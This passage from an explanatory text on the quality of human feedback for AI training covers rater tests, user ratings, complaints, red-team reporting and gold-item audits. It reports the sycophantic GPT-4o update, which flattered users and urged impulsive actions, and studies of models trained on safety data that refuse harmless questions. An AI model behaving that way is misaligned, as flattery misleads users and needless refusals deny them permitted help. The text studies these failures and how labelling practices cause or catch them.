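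Testing raters separately on each kind of task is essential. If the medicine company tested its raters on 200 pairs chosen from its whole dataset, they would score about 72% and pass. On 200 of the misleading pairs alone, they would score about 40% and fail. The company can't pick out the misleading pairs in advance, but it can test raters separately on questions about combining medicines.

If the untimed raters do much better than the timed ones, giving raters more time may be enough. If both groups do badly, the raters probably lack knowledge, and the task needs specialists, better tools or an automatic check.

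The trial also needs to be repeated as the policy changes. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programming judges were right 68.7% of the time before RLHF, which would just pass a trial with 250 programs. After RLHF they were right only 54.3% of the time and would fail. The judges on the reading task would have failed even before RLHF.

A developer who discards these labels should also leave similar prompts out of the stage where the policy trains against the reward model, until a better source of labels is available. Otherwise the reward model will still score the policy's answers to those prompts, using whatever it learned from easier pairs, including any preference for fluent arguments.

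## Using feedback from ordinary users

Users can judge far more answers than any team of paid raters, and they know what they meant to ask. But the developer can't choose who responds, set a time limit or plant gold items among their questions. The resulting errors can all be biased in the same direction, so collecting feedback from more users doesn't remove them.

### How a thumbs-up differs from a paid rating

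Paid raters judge every pair in their queue, but users give feedback only when they choose to. Suppose the medicine assistant gives 10,000 users the confident wrong answer about the cold-and-flu powder and another 10,000 the cautious right answer. In both groups, 70% of users are satisfied, and 2% of those satisfied users press thumbs-up. Among dissatisfied users, 2% press thumbs-down after the confident answer, but 6% do after the cautious one because it told them to read the packet.

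| | Confident wrong answer | Cautious right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 140 | 140 |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 180 |
| Positive share of ratings | 70% | 44% |

Users like the two answers equally, but the wrong one scores 26 points higher in the ratings. The company could check for this effect by asking a random sample of users for ratings and comparing them with the volunteers' ratings.

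A thumbs-up also rates one answer instead of comparing two. A difficult question or an irritable rater affects both answers in a preference pair, but a single rating mixes the quality of the answer with everything else about the conversation, including whether the user wanted to hear what it said. Single ratings don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which compares pairs. Developers can train a separate model to predict them, or use a method such as KTO, which learns directly from unpaired examples of good and bad answers.

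Users usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a break-up message. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. People who don't know that an answer misled them have no reason to mark it down. The study couldn't show how the same users would have rated a better answer, so it doesn't prove that they preferred the harmful ones.

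Users judge answers to their own questions, so they are well placed to say whether an email sounds right coming from them. But they are poor judges when a question rests on their own mistaken belief, which is why Shapira and colleagues expect training on such ratings to produce more sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When someone jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal, it answered that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025).

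OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, changes to memory, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

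The update's results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with the rest. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users given the update preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, though the company's own rules discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

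The A/B test was a poor check on this update in particular. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should get more of them, whether its answers have become better or just more flattering.

OpenAI writes that some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, which would have been a clearer warning. In both accounts, OpenAI put the users' approval above the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

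By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the version from late March, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the recent versions that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

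### How firmly OpenAI knows the cause

What OpenAI changed, which tests it ran and why it went ahead are on record, but the cause of the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

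Neither account describes repeating the training without the thumbs reward, which is the obvious experiment. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams had found they weighted the exchanges users liked too heavily. This is plausible and fits the theory, but it comes from an internal investigation that outsiders can't check.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every checkpoint of fully open training pipelines and finds that most of it arises before preference training, while the model learns from general text and example answers. OpenAI's updates also include new training on example answers, so the thumbs reward isn't the only possible cause of the sudden rise in its model's sycophancy after a single update. But that rise may have a different cause from most sycophancy in open models.

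### What has changed since

OpenAI first promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, steer models away from sycophancy in training and system prompts, and let more users test models before release. In May it added that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers, let users opt in to an early-testing phase, and announce even subtle updates, but it didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

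GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic. OpenAI addressed the problem in training because it had found system prompts less effective, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. *GPT-5s Are Alive* reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added more tests, including one for emotional reliance on the model.

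OpenAI kept using signals from users. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on users' preferences, their switches between models, and measured correctness. A biased signal can do less damage here, because it can make the router favour the more agreeable model but can't teach either model to flatter. Commercial pressure has continued, however. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

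Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a reward model need not pick up all the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Who's in Charge?* tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 invented prompts written to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not substantially raise the share of such answers, even though users seem to like them, but it did not substantially lower it either.

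### Learning from complaints in conversations

Users also give feedback in words, by pointing out an error or rephrasing a request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such remarks in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat from people who shared their conversation logs in exchange for free access to GPT models. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback, mostly negative, in more than half of the later user messages.

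Users rarely praised the model's answers. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to make the model break its rules, and who praised harmful answers to encourage more of them. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best ones. A developer who rewards every "great answer" would therefore reward different things in the two datasets.

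Liu and colleagues then trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. One method, KTO, used only whether the feedback was positive or negative. In the others, the small models learned to imitate new answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, which either answered the user's question afresh or revised the criticised answer using the complaint. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers to the 80 short questions in MT-Bench and to 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat.

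| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, criticised prompts, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Revised answers, criticised prompts, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

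New answers to random prompts also helped, so much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but did worse than ignoring it on the harder ones. With LMSYS data, using the complaint again lowered both WildBench scores, and it raised the MT-Bench score only for Vicuna.

One likely reason is that the training paired the user's first message with an answer to the second. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, the model learns to give a vegan recipe when a user asks only for pasta. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. Some of the noise also came from the researchers' automatic feedback detector rather than the users. In a test on fully labelled conversations, the detector found only 36%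 of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

### Whether users know something the model doesn't

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results understate the value of feedback because of faults in the AI judges. They planted four kinds of error, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety detail, in a strong model's answers to 500 hard prompts, mostly in programming and maths. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with or without simulated feedback that explained how to fix it. A second test used 1,000 real complaints.

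| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed: without → with feedback | 86% → 96% | 49% → 81% |
| Real complaints resolved: without → with feedback | 70% → 89% | 26% → 53% |

Even telling the models only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, helped them fix more of the planted errors. The share fixed rose by 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

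The researchers then took the pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem and asked an AI judge which revision was better, allowing ties. For the larger model's revisions, the judge chose correctly in 55% of the pairs with planted errors but only 34% of those with real complaints. Revisions made without feedback changed style more often than substance, and the judge seems to have preferred their polish.

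This is good evidence that a correct complaint helps a model repair an answer, and that an AI judge can miss the repair. The evidence from real users is weaker. A human annotator and the AI agreed poorly on whether a revision had resolved a real user's complaint, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 for planted errors. More seriously, a complaint counted as resolved if the revision did what the user wanted, and real users can be mistaken, whereas the planted errors were known to be errors. If a user tells the medicine assistant that painkillers and cold remedies never overlap, an answer that agrees would count as resolving the complaint.

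These findings don't overturn those of Liu and colleagues either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training. The blind spot they found may explain why a reward model in the earlier study didn't prefer revisions that used the complaint. It explains the fall on WildBench less convincingly, because the judge there was scoring answers to new questions and had no repair to overlook.

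The later study offers a remedy that wasn't tried in the earlier one. Before testing the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove any that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, and only 48% remained. A developer could train on the remaining complaints and have experts, instead of an AI judge, grade the trained model's answers to new questions. For the medicine assistant, a pharmacist would first have to remove the false complaints.

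### Users who choose between two answers

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. This yields ordinary preference pairs, but some users click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two answers from models of different strength, so that careful users reveal themselves by choosing the stronger model more often. They assume that

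P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + a × (m − 1/2),

where m is how often a careful judge would pick it and a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for full care. If m is 0.74, an attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a coin-flipper about 25 times. If m is only 0.6, the attentive user's figure drops to 30, which chance alone could easily produce. The developer also needs a separate estimate of m, because full attention with m = 0.6 predicts the same choices as an attentiveness of 0.2 with m = 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs.

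The method was tested on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Keeping only the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. Filtering did not help when both answers in a choice came from the same model.

The simulated users were either careful or random, so we can learn little from the experiment about sincere mistakes. The formula doesn't account for a user who reads closely but is consistently misled. If the stronger model is also more confident, a user who always trusts confidence will look exceptionally attentive, while a pharmacist who often rejects that model's answers will look careless. The method is therefore useful against idle clicking, but it could worsen a bias that users share.

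### Deciding what to do with the signal

The safest use of user feedback is to find conversations for experts to review, and the sample has to include answers that users liked. In the table of 520 thumbs ratings above, the wrong answer received 60 of the 240 thumbs-downs and 140 of the 280 thumbs-ups. A pharmacist who read only the complaints would spend three quarters of the time on correct answers and miss most of the dangerous ones.

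Monitoring works best for sudden faults, such as an update that cuts answers short. Slow trends are harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025, but it couldn't determine whether the change was in the model, its users or which users chose to give ratings. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people complain about those mistakes, and other conversations make up more of the data.

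Training on the signal carries the most risk, and its weight matters a great deal. Suppose the medicine company's main reward favours the cautious answer by 0.3, the thumbs reward favours the confident wrong one by 1.0, and the company uses a weighted average of the two. With the same starting policy as before (30% confident wrong answers) and an optimisation pressure of 5, training gives these results:

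| Weight on the thumbs reward | Confident wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 56% |

Training makes the problem worse once the weight on thumbs ratings exceeds 0.3 / (0.3 + 1.0), or about 23%. But no single cap is safe for every topic. If the main reward scores the two answers equally, a weight of just 10% raises the share of wrong answers from 30% to 41%. A company could use thumbs ratings for questions of tone or layout and leave them out for medical advice.

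Delayed outcomes are a better guide than instant reactions if the company measures the right ones. People returning every day isn't evidence that the answers help them, since the sycophantic GPT-4o did well on that measure. The medicine company could instead contact a random sample of users a week later and ask what they did and whether the answer conflicted with the packet or a pharmacist's advice. Some people will never discover they took too much paracetamol, so the company still needs experts to check a random sample of answers.

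Before release, a company can test a model for sycophancy the way Fein and colleagues tested reward models, by adding a user's wrong belief to questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. The test should also include users who object to a correct answer. A separate set of questions, in which the user's belief is correct, helps detect a model that has merely learned to contradict people. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in how often the model wrongly agrees with users takes about 700 questions per version, if each version gets its own random sample. The company should decide what result would block the release before it sees the A/B figures, because people may be reluctant to block a model that has proved popular.

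## Recording what red-teamers find

Red-teamers look for failures that users run into only by accident, which makes red-teamers' reports valuable when failures are rare. But a red-teamer who has spent several messages trying to get a harmful answer may be too ready to believe they got one.

### From a report to a training label

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic turned such work into training data. Crowdworkers talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. After each message, they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these pairs to train a reward model for harmlessness, with the less harmful answer marked as preferred. At the end of the conversation, the crowdworkers rated their attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Developers can also use such judgments to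 train a program that detects harmful text, or they can write a refusal to replace each reported answer and train the model on the refusals.

Suppose a red-teamer asks the medicine assistant for the daily limit of paracetamol, and the assistant gives the correct figure with a warning not to exceed it. The red-teamer reports a failure because someone could misuse the figure. If the company then trains the assistant to refuse, people who need the limit won't get it. The opposite mistake happens when the assistant wrongly says a cold-and-flu powder is safe to take with paracetamol, and the red-teamer believes this and records the answer as safe. The fault then goes uncorrected, and the company's data marks it as acceptable.

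*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both mistakes in public safety datasets. One label marked an assistant as harmful for asking what the user needed help with. Another marked a list of insults for French people as safe. The paper's algorithm, which compares each label with the labels of similar texts, estimated that 12.4% of labels in Anthropic's red-team data were wrong, against an average of 6.2% across 11 datasets. These estimates are rough because people did not check every label the algorithm flagged, and because the algorithm assumes that similar texts deserve the same label, although a correct warning and dangerous advice can use almost the same words.

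### A few percent of mistakes when failures are rare

Suppose the medicine company's red-teamers record 10,000 answers, of which 200 are truly harmful. They are careful, and their flip rate is only 3% for both harmful and harmless answers.

| | Recorded as a failure | Recorded as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 194 | 6 | 200 |
| Truly harmless | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 488 | 9,512 | 10,000 |

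Although 97% of the labels are right, 60% of the reported failures are false. If the company trains the assistant to refuse in all 488 cases, most of that training will teach it to refuse needlessly. The reports become less reliable as the assistant gets safer, even if the red-teamers work as carefully as before. Only 11% of reports would be false if a fifth of the answers were harmful, but 86% would be false if one answer in 200 were.

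The six missed failures are negligible only if the mistakes are random. Suppose instead that half of the 200 harmful answers are confident wrong answers about combining medicines, and that red-teamers miss 60% of these, as the raters did in the earlier example. The data then record 60 such answers as safe and 40 as failures, so on balance the company is teaching the assistant that this fault is acceptable.

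### How safety data lead to needless refusals

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the red-team part of Anthropic's early preference dataset. They read about 4,200 conversations, each ending in the answer a red-teamer had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% of these answers were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined or explained the problem. In 44.5%, the assistant failed to understand or produced nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

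The red-teamers may have made no mistakes here, since a comparative label doesn't mean that the winning answer is good. A developer can avoid this problem by also asking whether each answer is acceptable on its own.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models on the data and tested them on safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Models trained only on the helpfulness part of the dataset refused about 0.1% of these questions, while models trained on the whole dataset refused 16 to 34%. One model refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing every example with an identity term in the prompt reduced needless refusals in two of the three models. The test counted answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so some of them may have been confused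 rather than cautious.

This experiment compares safety data with no safety data, so it can't show how many of the refusals came from bad labels. Correct labels can cause refusals too. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training on harmful requests paired with safe refusals raised the refusal rate on harmless but alarming-looking prompts above 20%. A false report probably does more damage per example, because it directly teaches the model to refuse a harmless request.

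The form of the replacement answer also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement of refusal from the reasons for it, and finds that the statement leads to needless refusals. Training on the reasons alone reduced needless refusals with little loss of safety. Having to write a reason might also expose a false report, since it is hard to explain why a correct dose limit is dangerous.

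### How far people agree that an attack succeeded

Anthropic's red-teamers reported success in about 35% of their attempts. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the transcripts on the same five-point scale. Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original red-teamer. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success and lower ratings as failure, and to 0.55 when the red-teamer's rating was also left out.

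Half of the six pairs among four raters include the red-teamer, so these figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.43 between a red-teamer and a reviewer. Red-teamers therefore judged somewhat differently from reviewers, but the reviewers also disagreed a good deal with one another. One likely reason is that Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Kappa can't show whether red-teamers claimed too many successes or too few.

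Agreement varies greatly with the type of harm. For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public competition to find harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Five professional safety raters checked each of about 1,500 submissions, and a majority judged roughly 29% of the pictures safe. The table shows how many pictures the participants and the raters placed in each harm category. The raters could assign a category that the participant hadn't, so their count is sometimes higher.

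| Type of harm | Participants | At least 1 rater | At least 2 raters | At least 3 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Hate and harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |

A majority vote would keep most reports of explicit images and discard almost every report of a stereotype. Participants may have reported stereotypes too freely, or the raters may not have recognised them. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds shaped their judgments, and say the raters were probably less diverse than the participants. The raters averaged 92% on gold items about image safety, but that score doesn't show which explanation is right, because gold items can only test for harms that the people who wrote them recognise.

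### Raters from the groups concerned

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters who judges the conversations. They gave each red-teamer a rule to try to make the model break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. Annotators from that group then judged whether the model had broken the rule. For comparison, annotators from other groups judged some of the same kinds of conversation. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged whether the model had broken the rules that needed their knowledge.

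Members of the targeted group found a violation in 45% of conversations. The figure for other annotators is uncertain because the paper gives 30% in the text and 39% in its results table. In the table, the difference between the two groups is clear for hate speech (50% against 41%), but the difference for stereotypes (44% against 41%) could be chance. Matching raters to groups may therefore recover only a small part of the stereotype reports that a majority vote would discard.

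Members of the targeted group and other annotators differed in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while the others more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. No true labels exist to show who was right, but a developer who uses only one kind of rater will miss some of what the other kind notices.

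Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both sets of reasons and gave a separate rating, and the researchers kept all three. Agreement was still moderate, at 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and 0.47 when ratings were reduced to yes or no. The written reasons revealed gaps in the rules. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a stereotype in a fictional story counted, and whether the model was at fault when a red-teamer tricked it. A developer can settle such questions by rewriting the rules.

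Like any check based on disagreement, arbitration misses shared mistakes. If two generalists each have a 60% chance of accepting a confident wrong answer about medicines, both will accept it 36% of the time.

Matching can also be hard on the red-teamers. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups did the red-teaming and reported high effort and some frustration. Of their 82 attempts, 52 counted as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. A form that allowed only "success" or "failure" would have hidden the ambiguity of those 14.

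### Automatic evaluators and cutoffs

Red-teaming often produces more answers than people can read, so many researchers leave the judging to software. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model doing the judging. Existing datasets also come with their own definitions of harm, and some of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) repurposed such datasets.

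Wan and colleagues then applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 answers, half from each of two Llama models. The evaluators were a list of refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four sets of instructions for an AI judge. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand, and counted 4.2% of the older model's answers and 5.0% of the newer one's as successful attacks. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 answers, but 39 of the 48 answers the researcher labelled as successful attacks were among the 112 on which the evaluators disagreed.

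The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer. Under the HarmBench classifier, the older model's failure rate was 4.4% and the newer one's was 1.9%, though that difference could be due to chance. Under OpenAI's moderation tool, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%. The tool had flagged many of the newer model's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Training on those labels would penalise the model for refusing.

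Labels can be very poor even when the overall rate they produce is plausible. Across both models, the moderation tool counted 58 successes, or 5.6%, close to the 4.6% in the human labels. But only 13 of those 58 matched a human-labelled success, and the tool missed the other 35 human-labelled successes. A developer should check individual labels as well as the total.

The success rate also depends on the cutoff. In one set of judgments, where an AI judge scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as success and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did.

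The human labels are a reference point rather than ground truth, because they come from a single annotator who could not verify some of the claims in the answers. With a different annotator, the evaluators might have ranked differently, but the spread between them doesn't depend on the labels.

### A procedure for recording results

The developer should write the harm criterion before anyone judges an answer, and specify in it whether an answer counts as harmful whenever it follows a harmful request or only if it could also cause harm. Wan and colleagues' annotator let this depend on the stakes. For requests about weapons or hacking, an answer that offered steps counted as harmful even if the steps wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. The medicine company might define a failure as advice that could injure someone who followed it, and state that a correct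 dose limit is not a failure. Useless answers need their own category so that nobody records them as good, safe answers.

Red-teamers may not need the full criterion. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The instructions ranged from no definition of harm to detailed criteria for each category. In their simulations, AI red-teamers given an explicit definition were less successful, even though the same AI judge scored every attempt. Human red-teamers may react differently, but a developer can give them a broad brief and save the detailed criterion for the judges.

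Someone other than the person who finds a failure should confirm it. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which collected examples written to fool language models, counts an error as verified only when other annotators confirm the correct answer. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) likewise reports claimed and validated errors separately.

In the medicine example, suppose a second person, also with a 3% flip rate, judges the 488 reported failures without seeing the red-teamer's verdict. If the two people's mistakes are independent, the second person confirms about 188 true reports and 9 false ones, so the share of false reports falls from 60% to under 5%. If the second person repeats half of the red-teamers' false alarms, the share falls only to 44%. The company should set rejected reports aside instead of relabelling them as safe, because about six of them are real failures.

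Claims that need special knowledge should go to specialists. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their crowdworkers could tell whether instructions for making a weapon or a drug were dangerous, and suggested letting the workers mark such cases.

Specialists can disagree too. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers about mental health using shared criteria. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they had different views of good care, with one putting safety first and another putting more weight on keeping the person engaged. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among human raters on a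 narrower task, judging answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. Those raters used criteria written with clinicians. Specific criteria may help, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that the criteria caused the higher agreement.

The developer should store every rater's vote, reasons and relevant background along with the final verdict, whoever the raters are. Adversarial Nibbler used the votes directly by giving participants 0.2 points for each of the five raters who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe. With these records, a developer can later change how many votes a verdict requires, or look for cases where specialists or members of an affected group were in the minority but saw something the others missed.

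As with users' ratings, someone has to re-judge a sample of the answers recorded as safe as well as checking the complaints. In the version of the medicine example with a shared bias, 63 of the 9,569 answers recorded as safe are harmful. A random sample of 300 would contain about two of them, and could easily contain none. Finding none would only rule out a rate of harmful answers above about 1%, or almost 100 missed failures.

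Sampling heavily where mistakes are likely is more efficient. If 545 of the answers recorded as safe concern combining medicines, and 60 of those are harmful, a sample of 100 from the 545 would contain about 11 harmful answers. A pharmacist should judge all 100.

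## Checking labels against known answers

Developers cannot find a mistake that most raters share by checking whether the raters agree. They need information from another source. They can compare the raters' labels with known answers, or change an item in a way that should have a predictable effect on its label and check whether the new label matches the prediction.

### Gold items

The simplest source of gold items is an expert with time to look things up, such as the pharmacist in the medicine example. A developer can also add an error to a correct answer, so that the original is known to be better, or use questions whose answers software can check.

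In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold items, each with a clear answer and the same format as the ordinary items. They tested such items against attention checks with 90 crowdworkers. Workers who got every gold item right were more accurate on the remaining items than workers who missed one. The attention checks separated good workers from bad ones less well.

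A few dozen gold items are enough to catch most raters who guess. With 30 items that each have two possible answers and a pass mark of 20, about 5% of raters who guess at random would pass, and about 3% of raters with 80% accuracy would fail. Gold items work only while raters can't recognise them, so a developer should scatter them through the queue, vary whether the right answer comes first, and retire items that many raters have seen.

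How a developer chooses gold items determines which mistakes those items can reveal. Liu and colleagues start with the pairs an existing reward model is most certain about, and suggest that experts then filter them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. But these are probably the easy pairs. In the medicine example, a reward model trained on the raters' choices scores the right answer 1.39 higher on ordinary pairs and the wrong answer 0.405 higher on misleading ones. Picking the most certain pairs would therefore fill the gold set with ordinary questions, and raters who trust confident answers would pass the check.

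### Auditing by type of item

In an audit, unlike with a gold item, an expert checks labels after raters have given them. Suppose the pharmacist checks one rater's label on each of 200 pairs. If the company draws the pairs at random, only about 40 will contain a confident wrong answer and a cautious right one. The table shows the expected accuracy with a 95% margin of error, in percentage points.

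| Audit | Ordinary pairs | Confident wrong vs cautious right | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random pairs | 80% ± 6 | 40% ± 15 | 72% ± 6 |
| 100 pairs of each type | 80% ± 8 | 40% ± 10 | 72% ± 7 |

With 40 misleading pairs, the plausible range runs from 25% to 55%, so the company can't tell whether raters are right more or less often than chance. With 100, the range only just stays below 50%. The second audit takes the pharmacist just as long and measures overall accuracy almost as precisely, provided the company weights the two results by how common each type is. A simple average would give 60% instead of 72%. The company would need about 370 misleading pairs to narrow the margin of error on them to 5 points.

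Since the company can't identify the misleading pairs, it has to sort by features that might mislead raters, such as a large difference in confidence, length or agreement with the user. The audit should also include pairs on which all five raters agreed. Part of it should still be random, because raters will have some biases that nobody suspected.

Without a trusted set of labels, even large errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, but people found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. In Wu's own experiments with swapped labels, statistical tests could detect 10% corruption, but they required either several trained models or a reference known to be clean.

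### The mirrored galaxies

A developer can sometimes detect a bias without knowing any true labels. Galaxy Zoo, a website that opened in July 2007, asked volunteers to sort pictures of galaxies into six classes. Two of the classes, S-wise and Z-wise, were for spirals that wind in opposite directions. If the universe has no preferred direction, the two should be about equally common.

In *Galaxy Zoo*, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) analysed more than 36 million votes from about 85,000 people, with about 39 votes per galaxy. Among galaxies on which over 80% of voters agreed, 18,471 were S-wise and 17,100 Z-wise, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The volunteers as a whole tended to choose S-wise, and giving more weight to those who usually agreed with the majority made no significant difference.

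To test whether the excess was real, Land and colleagues put about 91,000 galaxies back on the site, showing each as a plain black-and-white copy and as mirror images. Mirroring turns an S-wise galaxy into a Z-wise one, so a real excess should have switched to the opposite direction in the mirror images. The table gives the number of clear classifications in an effectively random sample.

| Version shown | Judged Z-wise | Judged S-wise |
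|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | 839 | 923 |
| Mirror image | 864 | 905 |
| Clear in both versions | 739 | 739 |

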